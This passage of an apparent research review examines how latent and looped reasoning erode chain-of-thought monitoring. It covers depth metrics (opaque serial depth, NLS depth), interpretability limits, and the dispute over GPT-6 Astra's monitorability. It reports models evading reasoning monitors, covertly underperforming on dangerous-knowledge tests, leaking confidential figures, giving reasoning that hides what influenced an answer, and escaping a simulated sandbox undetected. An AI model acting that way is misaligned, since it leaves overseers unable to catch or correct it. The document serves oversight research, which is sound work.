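Training could make that transcript much less reliable. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) presents a method for reinforcement learning directly on blended tokens, which would reward a model for using the weaker tokens in each blend well. Coconut did receive training, and it seems to have learned to use weaker options in a similar way. In one ProsQA puzzle, Hao and colleagues made the model switch to words after its first continuous thought, and the most likely branch had a probability of only 0.33. After the second thought,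 the model gave 0.87 to a step on a different branch. They interpret this as a search that holds several options open and then narrows them down. Someone who read only the top option after the first thought would have followed the wrong branch.

Reasoning can also lose its readable meaning when a model writes it in invented tokens. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary, with names like TOKEN_A and no initial meaning. In their method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, the model writes up to 128 of these tokens before it answers.

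Training first has to make the invented tokens useful. Each example consists of a question, a written solution, a string of invented tokens and an answer. The invented tokens can attend to the written solution, but the answer can't, so anything the answer takes from the solution must come through the invented tokens. Next, the model learns to produce a string of invented tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of these two steps, reinforcement learning rewards strings that lead to answers another language model scores highly.

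On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B scored 90.8% with an average of 144 tokens. The same model with equivalent training in written reasoning scored 92.6% with 1,671 tokens. The models' built-in thinking mode was off for all these tests, so the comparison isn't with Qwen3-8B at its best. Most of the experiments used models of three to eight billion parameters, with some tests at 32 billion.

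The method removed much less of the text on harder problems. On AIME 2025, the output averaged 3,438 tokens, compared with 9,343 for written reasoning, and accuracy was 24.4% instead of 25.6%. Since the model could write at most 128 invented tokens, more than 3,300 tokens of the average output must have been ordinary text. The model presumably wrote most of its working in the answer itself, where a monitor could still read it.

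Where the invented tokens do replace the reasoning, the log is complete, but people can't read it. Each token is one of 64, so it carries at most six bits, and a full string holds at most 768 bits, which is less than 50 ordinary tokens can hold. The tokens still appear to carry content, because accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8% when the researchers shuffled them. Ramji and colleagues suggest that people could study the strings as a new kind of record for monitoring. So far they have shown that the model uses some tokens far more than others, but they haven't translated any of them.

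Abstract Chain-of-Thought also requires no pretraining. A developer could add it after reviewing a model's architecture, so a check made only before pretraining would miss it. Anyone with an open-weight model and a modest cluster could add it too, since the reinforcement learning took at most 32 Nvidia H100 chips.

### Reading the internal states

When a model reasons in vectors instead of text, the developer can usually still recover the vectors, but may not be able to read them with interpretability tools. Coconut's thoughts involve no random sampling, so anyone with the weights and the input can compute them again. Huginn starts from random states and the improved version of Soft Thinking adds noise, so recomputing their reasoning also requires a logged seed. Rounding errors may matter more than in a standard model, because there are no written tokens between steps to stop small differences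 from growing.

Reading the vectors is the harder part. The simplest tool is the logit lens, which converts a vector from the middle of a computation into words as if it were the final one. Researchers also use linear probes and activation patching. In patching, they copy activations from one run into another and see whether the answer changes, which shows whether the model is using those activations. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applies all three methods to CODI, a model similar to Coconut that learns to match the internal states of a model that writes out its reasoning.

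These tools have had some success. When Hao and colleagues converted Coconut's first thought into words on a math problem, the likely words often included intermediate numbers from the calculation. Von Busch (2026) decoded Huginn's state after each loop and saw answers change from wrong to right. That study was a five-week course project with largely qualitative analysis, so it is weak evidence.

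Other attempts have found much less. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* used the logit lens and a variant adapted to Huginn's closing layers to look for intermediate steps in arithmetic. It found little sign of a structured chain but did not rule one out. This doesn't contradict von Busch, because an answer can improve from loop to loop without the model taking separate steps that a person would recognize. Geiping and colleagues tracked Huginn's vectors and found that they moved in regular orbits on numerical prompts. An overseer can detect such a pattern without knowing what the model is computing.

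When tools find no reasoning in a model's loops, an overseer can't tell whether the model wasn't reasoning there or the tools missed it. With written text, an overseer can at least see that a passage is unreadable.

Even the successful attempts to decode latent reasoning mostly involve arithmetic and logic problems whose intermediate steps the researchers already knew, so they could recognize those steps in the decoded output. Coconut and CODI are especially favorable cases because they learn from human-readable solutions. If a frontier model developed its own latent methods through reinforcement learning, researchers would have no known steps to look for, and its intermediate states might not match any human concept.

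Linear probes, which are just entering production use, need less interpretation. A probe can flag a known problem using little compute, but training one requires labeled examples. Developers can currently use the reasoning text to help decide which examples involve deception, for instance. If that text disappears, developers lose an important source of labels when overseers most need the probes. Written reasoning can also reveal a motive that nobody thought to look for, which a probe can't.

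Natural language autoencoders, which researchers introduced in May 2026, are closer to a replacement for written reasoning. One part of the system turns a model's activations into a block of text, and a second part tries to rebuild the activations from that text. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the difference between the original and rebuilt activations. Unlike a probe, the system produces an open-ended description that a person can read.

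An accurate copy of the vectors shows only that the text contains their information in some form. Redwood Research points out that if the system can write long enough passages and training strongly rewards accurate copies, the words may become an arbitrary code for the vectors. The text could then read as plausible English but have a different meaning for the part of the system that reconstructs the vectors from it. The descriptions also begin as reasonable-sounding guesses about what the model might be thinking, so their fluency is no evidence that they are right. A developer would need separate tests of their accuracy, such as changing a claim in the description and checking whether the model's behavior changes accordingly.

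Redwood Research doubts that reading internal states will fully substitute for written reasoning, and predicts that it will work less well as models grow. Google DeepMind researchers offer some evidence to the contrary, arguing that they can often understand the internal states of DiffusionGemma, a model that generates text by a different process. Nobody has shown that the methods reviewed here can recover a plan or a motive from a frontier model as reliably as a monitor can read one in plain text. Until someone does, developers have good reason to treat interpretability as an addition to reasoning text, and to treat losing that text as a real disadvantage.

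Reasoning in internal states is harder to check for outsiders than for the developer, because outsiders have less access to the model. A developer can hand over a transcript of written reasoning, as OpenAI did with METR, without giving anyone the model. To read internal states, an outside team would need the weights or a supervised way to run them, plus specialists who know that architecture.

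## Measuring how much computation goes unwritten

An outsider who can't read a model's internal states may still be able to estimate how much reasoning would fit in them. Anyone with a full description of the architecture can estimate how many steps in a row the model can take before it has to write something down, without the weights and even before training starts. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no human-readable step.

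### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth, a concept from complexity theory, as their measure. They break the model down into gates, each of which either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Counting layers would be simpler, but people disagree about what a layer is. Some would count a normalization step (which rescales a vector) as a separate layer, and attention involves more sequential steps than a plain matrix multiplication.

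Work done in parallel adds little depth. To add up 1,024 numbers, a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the totals in pairs, and keep going until it finishes after 10 rounds. A sum of n numbers has a depth of ⌈log₂ n⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. A wide model can therefore do a lot of arithmetic in one pass and still be shallow.

Many circuits compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest one. It also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a giant table of answers to every possible input would make any model look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the depth. All the depths in this section are upper bounds. A low bound is evidence that a model has little room for unwritten reasoning, but a high bound might only mean that nobody has found a shallower circuit.

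Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (depth 1) and replaces a negative result with zero (depth 1), for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four inputs by weights (1), adds the four products in pairs (2), and replaces a negative result with zero (1), for a depth of 4.
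- The output multiplies four inputs by weights (1) and adds them up (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

Measuring a language model's opaque serial depth also requires deciding which points in its computation are readable. The depth is the longest path between two such points with no readable point in between. In a standard transformer, every token is readable, so the depth is that of a single forward pass, and it stays almost the same whether the model writes ten tokens of reasoning or 10,000.

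The researchers calculated bounds by hand for Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models, at the longest text length each model supports. They also released a program that calculates a bound from a model's code.

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound from the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
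| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The program's bounds are about 28% higher than the hand calculations because it follows the code as written and misses shortcuts. For example, it may count adding a constant to a sum as an extra step, when a circuit could include the constant in the sum without adding a step. But the program takes a few seconds, while checking a new architecture by hand can take hours.

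### How depth grows in different designs

The exact numbers matter less than how they grow when a developer changes the design. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens in the text, D the width (the length of each token's vector) and C the number of latent reasoning steps. The growth rates leave out constant factors. The last column gives a rough example for a model with 60 layers and 1,000 tokens or latent steps.

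| Design | Where an unreadable path can go | Growth of depth | Steps up or along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Up the layers | L × (log T + log D) | 60 |
| Recurrent network | Up the layers, or along the text | (L + T) × log D | 1,060 |
| Latent reasoning | Up, along, and back down to the first layer | L × C × (log T + log D) | 60,000 |
| Persistent opaque memory | Anywhere, including through earlier sessions | No limit | No limit |

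A recurrent network replaces attention with a state that it updates at each token and passes on to the next. The path of unwritten computation can run the length of the text, but it never returns to a lower layer, so its maximum length grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens. In latent reasoning, the path passes through all the layers again at every step, so its length grows with the number of layers times the number of steps. A model with a memory made of vectors could read an entry, work on it and write it back indefinitely, so neither the size of the model nor the length of the text would limit the path.

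### Are mixture-of-experts models shallower?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran their program on a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model that uses 11 billion of its parameters for each token. The result was 4,096, far below the 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a dense model, which uses all of its roughly 12 billion parameters for each token. They concluded that MoE models are probably shallower than dense ones.

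This comparison is a poor test of routing. The MoE model has 28 layers and the program measured it on 512 tokens, while Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers and a text limit of about 128,000 tokens. If Gemma's depth fell in proportion to its layers, a 28-layer version would have a depth of about 6,570, which closes roughly two thirds of the gap. Gemma 3 also normalizes its vectors at three points in each layer where a plain transformer doesn't, which adds about 50 to the hand-calculated depth of each layer in the 12B model. If the MoE model lacks those steps, they would account for most of the remaining difference. The MoE model's smaller width and shorter text would also explain some of it.

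Routing itself gives little reason to expect a shallower model. In the researchers' analysis, an expert block and an ordinary feed-forward block grow in depth at the same rate. MoE could still reduce depth indirectly, because developers can add experts instead of layers to increase the parameter count, but they don't have to. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an MoE model with 1.6 trillion parameters, has 61 layers according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), one fewer than the dense Gemma 3 27B. A fair test would run the program on two models with the same number of layers, width and text length, one with routing and one without.

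### NLS depth

The result depends far more on which points are counted as readable than on the arithmetic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a point is readable. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning using only the information at that point. The other is to ask whether training pushed that information toward human language and little else. They acknowledge that both involve judgment.

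Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, developed stricter rules at Redwood Research. They call the result NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A point counts as readable if it passes four tests:

1. Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point, which can include code, images or audio as well as text.
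2. The developer has not added outputs without a human meaning, such as raw vectors or invented tokens.
3. The developer has not directly modified the model to use its tokens as a code for some other kind of data, such as activations.
4. Training does not send corrections backward through the point.

The fourth test mostly follows from the others. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the corrections that adjust a model's weights stop at each sampled token. If they passed through the tokens, training could turn the information there into whatever form is most useful to the next layer, whether or not people could still understand it.

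A developer can apply all four tests before training, using only the architecture, the training plan and the intended deployment settings. This is their main advantage over measuring monitorability directly, which requires a finished model.

Sheffield and colleagues also allow more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit values. A circuit can then pack two 16-bit numbers into one value, merge several operations into one gate, and do much of the normalization in parallel with other work. This lowers the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954 at the same text length, so depths from the two methods are not comparable. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that companies report depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, calculated with the same method.

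For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and text length S, the approximate formula is:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The four log₂ d terms come from the large matrix multiplications in each layer, and log₂ S comes from attention's sum over the text. The 17 covers everything else, including the comparison of queries with keys. For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, which is very close to the result of the detailed calculation.

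Take a larger model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text length of 131,072 tokens. Since 8,192 is 2¹³ and 131,072 is 2¹⁷, its depth is:

60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160

Doubling the text length adds only 60 to the depth of 5,160, and doubling the width adds 240. Running the whole stack of layers twice for each token doubles the depth to 10,320. If the model instead takes 1,000 latent steps before it writes anything, the depth is 1,000 times as large, or 5.16 million.

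Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with written reasoning whose NLS depth exceeds 17,000. They estimate that depth in these models grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year and developers split it between parameters and data in the usual way, depth would rise by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. A second loop would add several years' worth of ordinary growth at once. The estimate assumes that developers will keep the same ratio of depth to width. But even if depth grew twice as fast, 1,000 latent steps would still be far outside the trend.

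Two models with the same depth can differ greatly in how much reasoning they do without writing it down. Training can teach a model to fit several written steps into one forward pass, as the GPT-2 models learned to do on the ProsQA puzzles, without changing its depth. A depth figure is best read as an upper limit on unwritten reasoning and used alongside tests of what a model can do without a chain of thought.

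### Written reasoning that nobody can read

If reinforcement learning gradually turns a model's reasoning into a private shorthand, the model's NLS depth stays the same, because the tokens still come from pretraining and the developer never directly gave them another use. Sheffield and colleagues defined the measure this way because nobody can know before training how legible the reasoning will be. They considered also requiring legible text, but worried that developers would then train the reasoning to look like clean English, which could make it less honest.

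The broader approach of Brown-Cohen and colleagues could give a much greater depth. They suggest paraphrasing the reasoning and checking whether the model's performance falls. If it does, the model may have relied on something in the text that people can't see, although paraphrasing can also hurt performance for harmless reasons. An overseer who decided that the shorthand was unreadable would have to count every forward pass in the reasoning as part of one long chain. For the 60-layer model, 1,000 tokens of shorthand would then have a depth of about 5.16 million instead of 5,160.

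The two groups also disagree about Soft Thinking, a method that feeds a weighted blend of likely tokens back into the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the blends as readable, partly because Wu and colleagues found that the model mostly follows the top token. Sheffield and colleagues treat them as unreadable because the model never saw blends in pretraining. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' view better fits the evidence on models without special training, but treating the blends as unreadable is safer for a developer that plans to train the model on them.

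A shallow model could also learn a hidden code from a deeper one. Developers often train a student model on a teacher model's outputs, and Sheffield and colleagues still count the student's tokens as readable. They want companies to disclose when the teacher has a high NLS depth, because the student might pick up skills it couldn't have developed on its own.

### DeltaNet layers and DeepSeek-V4-Pro

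Some newer models replace part of their attention with DeltaNet layers, which summarize the earlier text in a table of numbers and update it at each token. Although these layers resemble the recurrent network in the table above, their depth grows much more slowly than the length of the text. Each update is simple enough that a circuit can combine updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Combining 131,072 updates would take 17 rounds. Each round takes several steps, so DeltaNet layers are still deeper than ordinary attention.

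These models usually apply the updates one at a time when they generate text. Their depth is still low because it is defined by the function the model computes, and a function with a shallow circuit doesn't need a long chain of reasoning. This argument is sound in theory, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that real models may be much less efficient than the best possible circuit. They suggest that practical decisions might rely only on circuits that experts consider reasonable. Sheffield and colleagues find that Kimi-K3, an open-weight model with DeltaNet layers, has an unusually high NLS depth for its number of layers. They consider this somewhat concerning, but probably less so than if the same depth came from stacking more layers.

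DeepSeek-V4-Pro is deep for a less worrying reason. It carries four vectors between layers instead of one, and mixes them using a 4 × 4 table of weights whose rows and columns must each add up to one. To meet that condition, the model divides every column by its total, then every row by its total, and repeats the process 20 times. These steps have to happen in order, so each use of the procedure adds 100 to the NLS depth. The model uses it twice per layer:

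100 × 2 × 61 = 12,200

Each use takes in only 16 numbers and involves no learned parameters, so it couldn't carry out a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call the result a flaw in their definition. Larger gates would fix this case, since a gate with two 256-bit inputs could take in all 16 numbers and do the whole procedure in one step. But gates that large could also do the work of learned parts of a network that have few inputs in one step, unless the rules counted the weights as inputs too.

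The choice of algorithm also affects the figure. *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) replaces the repeated divisions with Newton's method, which typically needs far fewer rounds. NLS depth allows a substitute circuit if the model's outputs stay essentially the same. If Newton's method met that condition and each round were shallow enough, DeepSeek's bound would fall without any change to the model.

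The procedure may not explain all of the excess. Sheffield and colleagues report that ignoring it shortens the deepest path by 25%, which would reduce the depth from at least 12,200 to at least 9,150. The formula gives about 5,400 for a standard transformer with the same layers, width and text length. DeepSeek's attention is not standard, so the remaining excess could also come from harmless operations, but someone would have to check what they are.

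### Loops that share a cache

A looped model normally keeps separate keys and values for every loop. When it processes a new token, loop 5, for example, reads only what loop 5 stored for earlier tokens, so a late loop can't pass anything back to an early one. Limiting the number of loops per token therefore limits the depth of the computation.

To save memory, Geiping and colleagues tried sharing the cache between loops in Huginn. They gave each token a fixed number of cache slots, which the loops read and write in rotation. With 16 slots, loop 17 overwrites what loop 1 stored. With only four slots, the model scored 5.86 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 5.63 for the standard version.

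Because later loops overwrite earlier ones' slots, a token's early loops can read results from the previous token's late loops. Suppose a model runs 32 loops per token and has four slots. Loops 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29 all write to slot 1, which ends up holding the keys and values from loop 29. The next token's first loop reads that slot, so it can build on a result that already took 28 loops. When that token reaches loop 29, the chain of computation is 56 loops long, and the following token can continue it. After 1,000 tokens, the longest chain is about 28,000 loops, although each token went through only 32.

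A smaller cache makes the chain longer. With 16 slots, each token would add 16 loops to the chain instead of 28. A developer might shrink the cache just to save memory and greatly increase the model's opaque serial depth as a result. Sheffield and colleagues agree that depth in this design would grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

The formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. Huginn has a width of 5,280, so at a text length of 4,096 each layer adds about 81 to the depth. With separate storage, one pass of 132 layers has a depth of about 10,700. With four shared slots, 1,000 tokens would give a depth of about 9 million, more than the 60-layer model reaches with 1,000 latent steps. The transcript would still contain 1,000 ordinary tokens, and each would pass the tests for a readable point, but they could be filler while the useful results moved through the cache.

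Letting the model stop looping early can have the same effect, depending on which entries later tokens read. If an earlier token stopped at loop 12, a later token at loop 20 has no matching entry to read, so Huginn uses the deepest one available. This rule adds no depth if it is used only to fill such gaps. But if every loop reads the latest entry, even a token's first loop can build on the previous token's last loop. *Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Hierarchical Visual Cues Injection* (2026) describes a lookup that takes the most recent valid entry for the matching layer, so a reviewer would need to check whether it can return entries from later loops.

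None of this shows that Huginn reasons through its shared cache. Geiping and colleagues turned sharing on only after training, so the model had no chance to learn to use the extra depth. A model trained with a shared cache on hard problems would have the chance and a reason to learn to use that depth. For such a model, a depth figure for a single token would leave out almost the entire chain of computation. A developer would need to calculate depth over a whole response and disclose which loops can read which cache entries.

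## GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over recurrent depth

GPT-6 Astra is the only frontier model whose architecture has set off a public argument about oversight. OpenAI released it on September 3, 2026, with a detailed account of how well monitors could follow it, but said very little about how it works. The argument is mostly about whether a looped design caused the decline in monitorability that OpenAI measured.

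### The leak and the reply

On September 1, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, which lets a model do more work between tokens. Its source was an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. The publication added that the loss of visible reasoning wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra, but that people inside and outside OpenAI worried about developers pushing the technique much further.

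Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim (2026) reports in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. But several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*.

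Astra writes a chain of thought, and most of OpenAI's monitoring results depend on it. Some coverage made the design sound worse than it was. Kahn, for example, wrote that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder, but said the reasons were "not contingent on architecture changes". Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence. Constantin (2026) adds in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, which asked developers to report effects of this kind.

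If Pachocki's figure covers everything the model computes between readable tokens, it rules out the worst fears, because a model that took 1,000 latent steps before writing anything would far exceed it. The figure does not show whether Astra has loops. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, for example, the limit would be 200. A model could reach that limit with 200 separate layers, with 100 layers that it runs twice, or with 50 layers if it runs 25 of them once and the other 25 seven times.

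Ordinary growth would also have roughly doubled depth between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and Astra's. At the 22% a year that Sheffield and colleagues estimated, depth would have grown by a factor of 1.22³·⁵, or almost exactly 2, over those three and a half years.

But OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture when it released the model, so outsiders can't turn the ratio into a number of steps. Pachocki also didn't say whether he was counting steps for one token or for a whole response. If Astra's loops share a cache, the count for a response could be thousands of times the count for a token.

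### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what happened. On some tasks, the researchers plant a hint and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the first model's answer. On others, the monitor must work out which steps the first model took, or whether it cheated.

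The score is the monitor's true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate. A monitor that catches 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because its true negative rate is zero.

OpenAI ran the tests with three monitor scopes:

| Monitor | What it reads besides the task | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
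| CoT only | The reasoning text | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions only | Outputs, tool calls and their results | Higher |
| Full context | Reasoning and actions | Lower at most lengths |

The full-context result matters most in practice because OpenAI's own monitoring of Astra covers both its reasoning and its actions. Monitors got more useful information from Astra's actions than from Sol's, but not enough to make up for what was missing from Astra's reasoning.

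Some of the improvement in the actions-only score is also misleading. On one set of tasks, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better only because it hid them less skillfully. The improvement was real on two other sets, where Astra's final answers acknowledged the planted influence more often.

Most of the decline in the CoT-only score came from shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence. Astra also wrote little or no reasoning more often than Sol did. When OpenAI compared longer samples of reasoning that were similar in length, the gap largely closed on three sets of tasks. It remained on two others, one about destructive actions and one about health questions, where a planted influence changed Astra's answers but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

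Comparing the models at equal length helps explain the decline but understates what an overseer loses. Customers choose a reasoning effort, not a token count, and at medium effort Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every set of tasks.

### Control over the reasoning text

Overseers also want to know whether a model could disguise its reasoning if it tried. As an early warning, OpenAI measures controllability, the share of cases in which a model follows an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so a fair comparison uses texts of similar length. In texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their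 chains of thought, and that’s good* had reported the opposite finding.

UK AISI tested Astra before release and found the same change, with 93% compliance compared with 48% for Sol. In both evaluations, control weakened as the reasoning got longer.

OpenAI then instructed Astra to misbehave and avoid detection. Astra was much better than Sol at getting past monitors that read only its reasoning, especially at low reasoning effort. Monitors that also saw its actions did far better. In a test of sabotage inside a copy of OpenAI's systems, a sensitive full-context monitor missed almost nothing. OpenAI's production system sometimes failed to give such cases its highest priority, the level that pages the security team.

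Detection was weakest when the misbehavior was deliberately doing badly on a test. On a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra got wrong on purpose, compared with nearly all of Sol's. A wrong answer involves no suspicious action for a monitor to see. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra covertly underperforming on tests.

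OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text. When it gave Astra secret math problems too hard to solve without writing, a monitor always noticed. OpenAI infers that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. That inference understates the risk, because an agent can write out the innocent-looking steps of a harmful task and leave only its purpose unwritten.

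An ordinary product setting further reduced what outside overseers could see. UK AISI had to work from the reasoning summaries that customers receive, and up to 80% of these were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. The model's architecture did not cause this gap, and OpenAI could fix it without changing the model.

### How much Astra can do without writing

The test that bears most directly on recurrent depth is the no-CoT time horizon, the human working time of the hardest tasks a model can solve, at a set success rate, without written reasoning. Researchers collect problems with known or estimated human solving times, have the model answer immediately, and fit a curve to its successes and failures. A common choice is:

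P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to solve a problem, β controls how quickly the model's success rate falls as t increases, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

On competition math, UK AISI measured a 50% time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the system card. The institute published an updated study on December 2 and announced it in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that the updated study found horizons of about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about six minutes for any model tested before it.

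These results agree better than they first appear to. The September comparison is with Sol alone and gives an increase of 8.6 times, while the December comparison is with the best earlier model and gives an increase of a little under seven. UK AISI had little time for the September tests, so the move from 31 to 40 minutes probably reflects the method's limited precision more than Astra itself.

Contamination could have inflated both figures. If competition problems or their solutions were in Astra's training data, the model could have recalled some answers instead of working them out. UK AISI warned of this in September.

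*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* is a partial check because it uses a broader set of tasks, including logic puzzles and chains of lookups. It estimates the horizon at between eight minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the set. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had predicted that horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Even the low end of the new range is ahead of that forecast.

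LatentMathBench, an independent benchmark that appeared during the dispute, avoids contamination by generating its problems at random. Each problem gives starting values for a few variables and then a long list of small updates, such as "b = b - d". The model must reply with only the final value of one variable. The benchmark's author told the models not to reason and checked that they had used no reasoning tokens. Astra could follow about four times as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and about seven times as many as GPT-4.

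The author later found that Astra could sometimes predict the result of a long, simple problem with statistical shortcuts. Two new versions ruled out the most obvious shortcuts, the first by using only swaps and the second by using addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. All the models did worse on these, but Astra still led by a factor of about three. The author cautioned that this lead proves nothing by itself. There were no results for the newest Claude models because Anthropic's systems blocked the requests.

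The author concludes that computation depth is a poor guide to how much serial reasoning a model can do without writing it out, since Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4 but followed seven times as many steps. The numbers support that conclusion, but they don't show that Astra has a hidden recurrent channel, because a standard transformer can combine some kinds of steps in pairs instead of taking them one at a time. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so a model could in principle work through 64 swaps in six rounds by repeatedly combining pairs. Good training might have taught Astra to do this, while GPT-4 never learned to.

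### Capability, architecture or training

OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to greater capability. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki writes that better pretraining makes models much smarter even without written reasoning, and that models are getting better at manipulating the reasoning they do write. He also cites the settings models now work in, where their reasoning mixes with messages to people, tools and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself unsupervised.

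The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka also doubts that loops are to blame. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), he argues that a stronger model writes less reasoning because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. He notes that GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody called Sol less interpretable. His argument explains well why Astra writes less, but not why it sometimes wrote at length and still left out what had influenced it, or why its scores jumped so much on tests that allow no writing.

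In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which OpenAI published in November, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that no-CoT reasoning improves as a model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A perplexity of four means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. They also found that "some architectural changes" improve no-CoT reasoning. This is compatible with Pachocki's September statement if Astra's architectural changes had only a small effect, but it means OpenAI can't dismiss architecture as a cause in general.

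Critics reply that Astra's jump is too large to fit the usual trend. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) accepts the link with perplexity but argues that looping can raise no-CoT ability further. *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written satirical summary of that post, reports that Astra lies about 6.6 standard deviations above a trend fitted only to earlier models, while OpenAI's own trend line includes Astra. A satirical site is a poor source for the exact figure, but the objection to including Astra is sound, because a line fitted partly to Astra will pass closer to it.

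The break in the trend shows that something changed between Sol and Astra, but not what. Astra also improved sharply elsewhere, scoring 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of logic puzzles and generalization, where Sol had scored 7.8%. The two explanations also overlap. If looping lowered Astra's perplexity, then "greater capability" and "architecture" describe the same cause, and OpenAI's distinction between them is of little use to an overseer.

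Training can produce similar effects without a change in architecture. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes making models less monitorable by compressing their reasoning, training them against a monitor, and fine-tuning them on synthetic documents. Compression in particular resembles what happened with Astra. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can raise controllability, and Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, reported that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. OpenAI had also accidentally graded the reasoning of several earlier models during training, but found no clear harm from this. It says that direct pressure on the reasoning does not explain Astra's decline.

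The decline therefore probably has more than one cause. Training most likely explains the rise in controllability, since OpenAI could observe the rise during one stage of training. The strongest evidence for the role of architecture is in the no-CoT results, where Astra gained most on tasks that require many sequential steps. But controllability and no-CoT ability aren't fully separate. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning can use its reasoning text for something else, and Korbak found that the two rise together.

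Other developers' models have also become harder to monitor. 凤凰网 reports that when Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape UK AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, it got out without alerting the monitor 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. UK AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor read only the model's actions, so hidden reasoning can't explain the missed escapes, and greater skill is a more natural explanation.

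### Separating the causes

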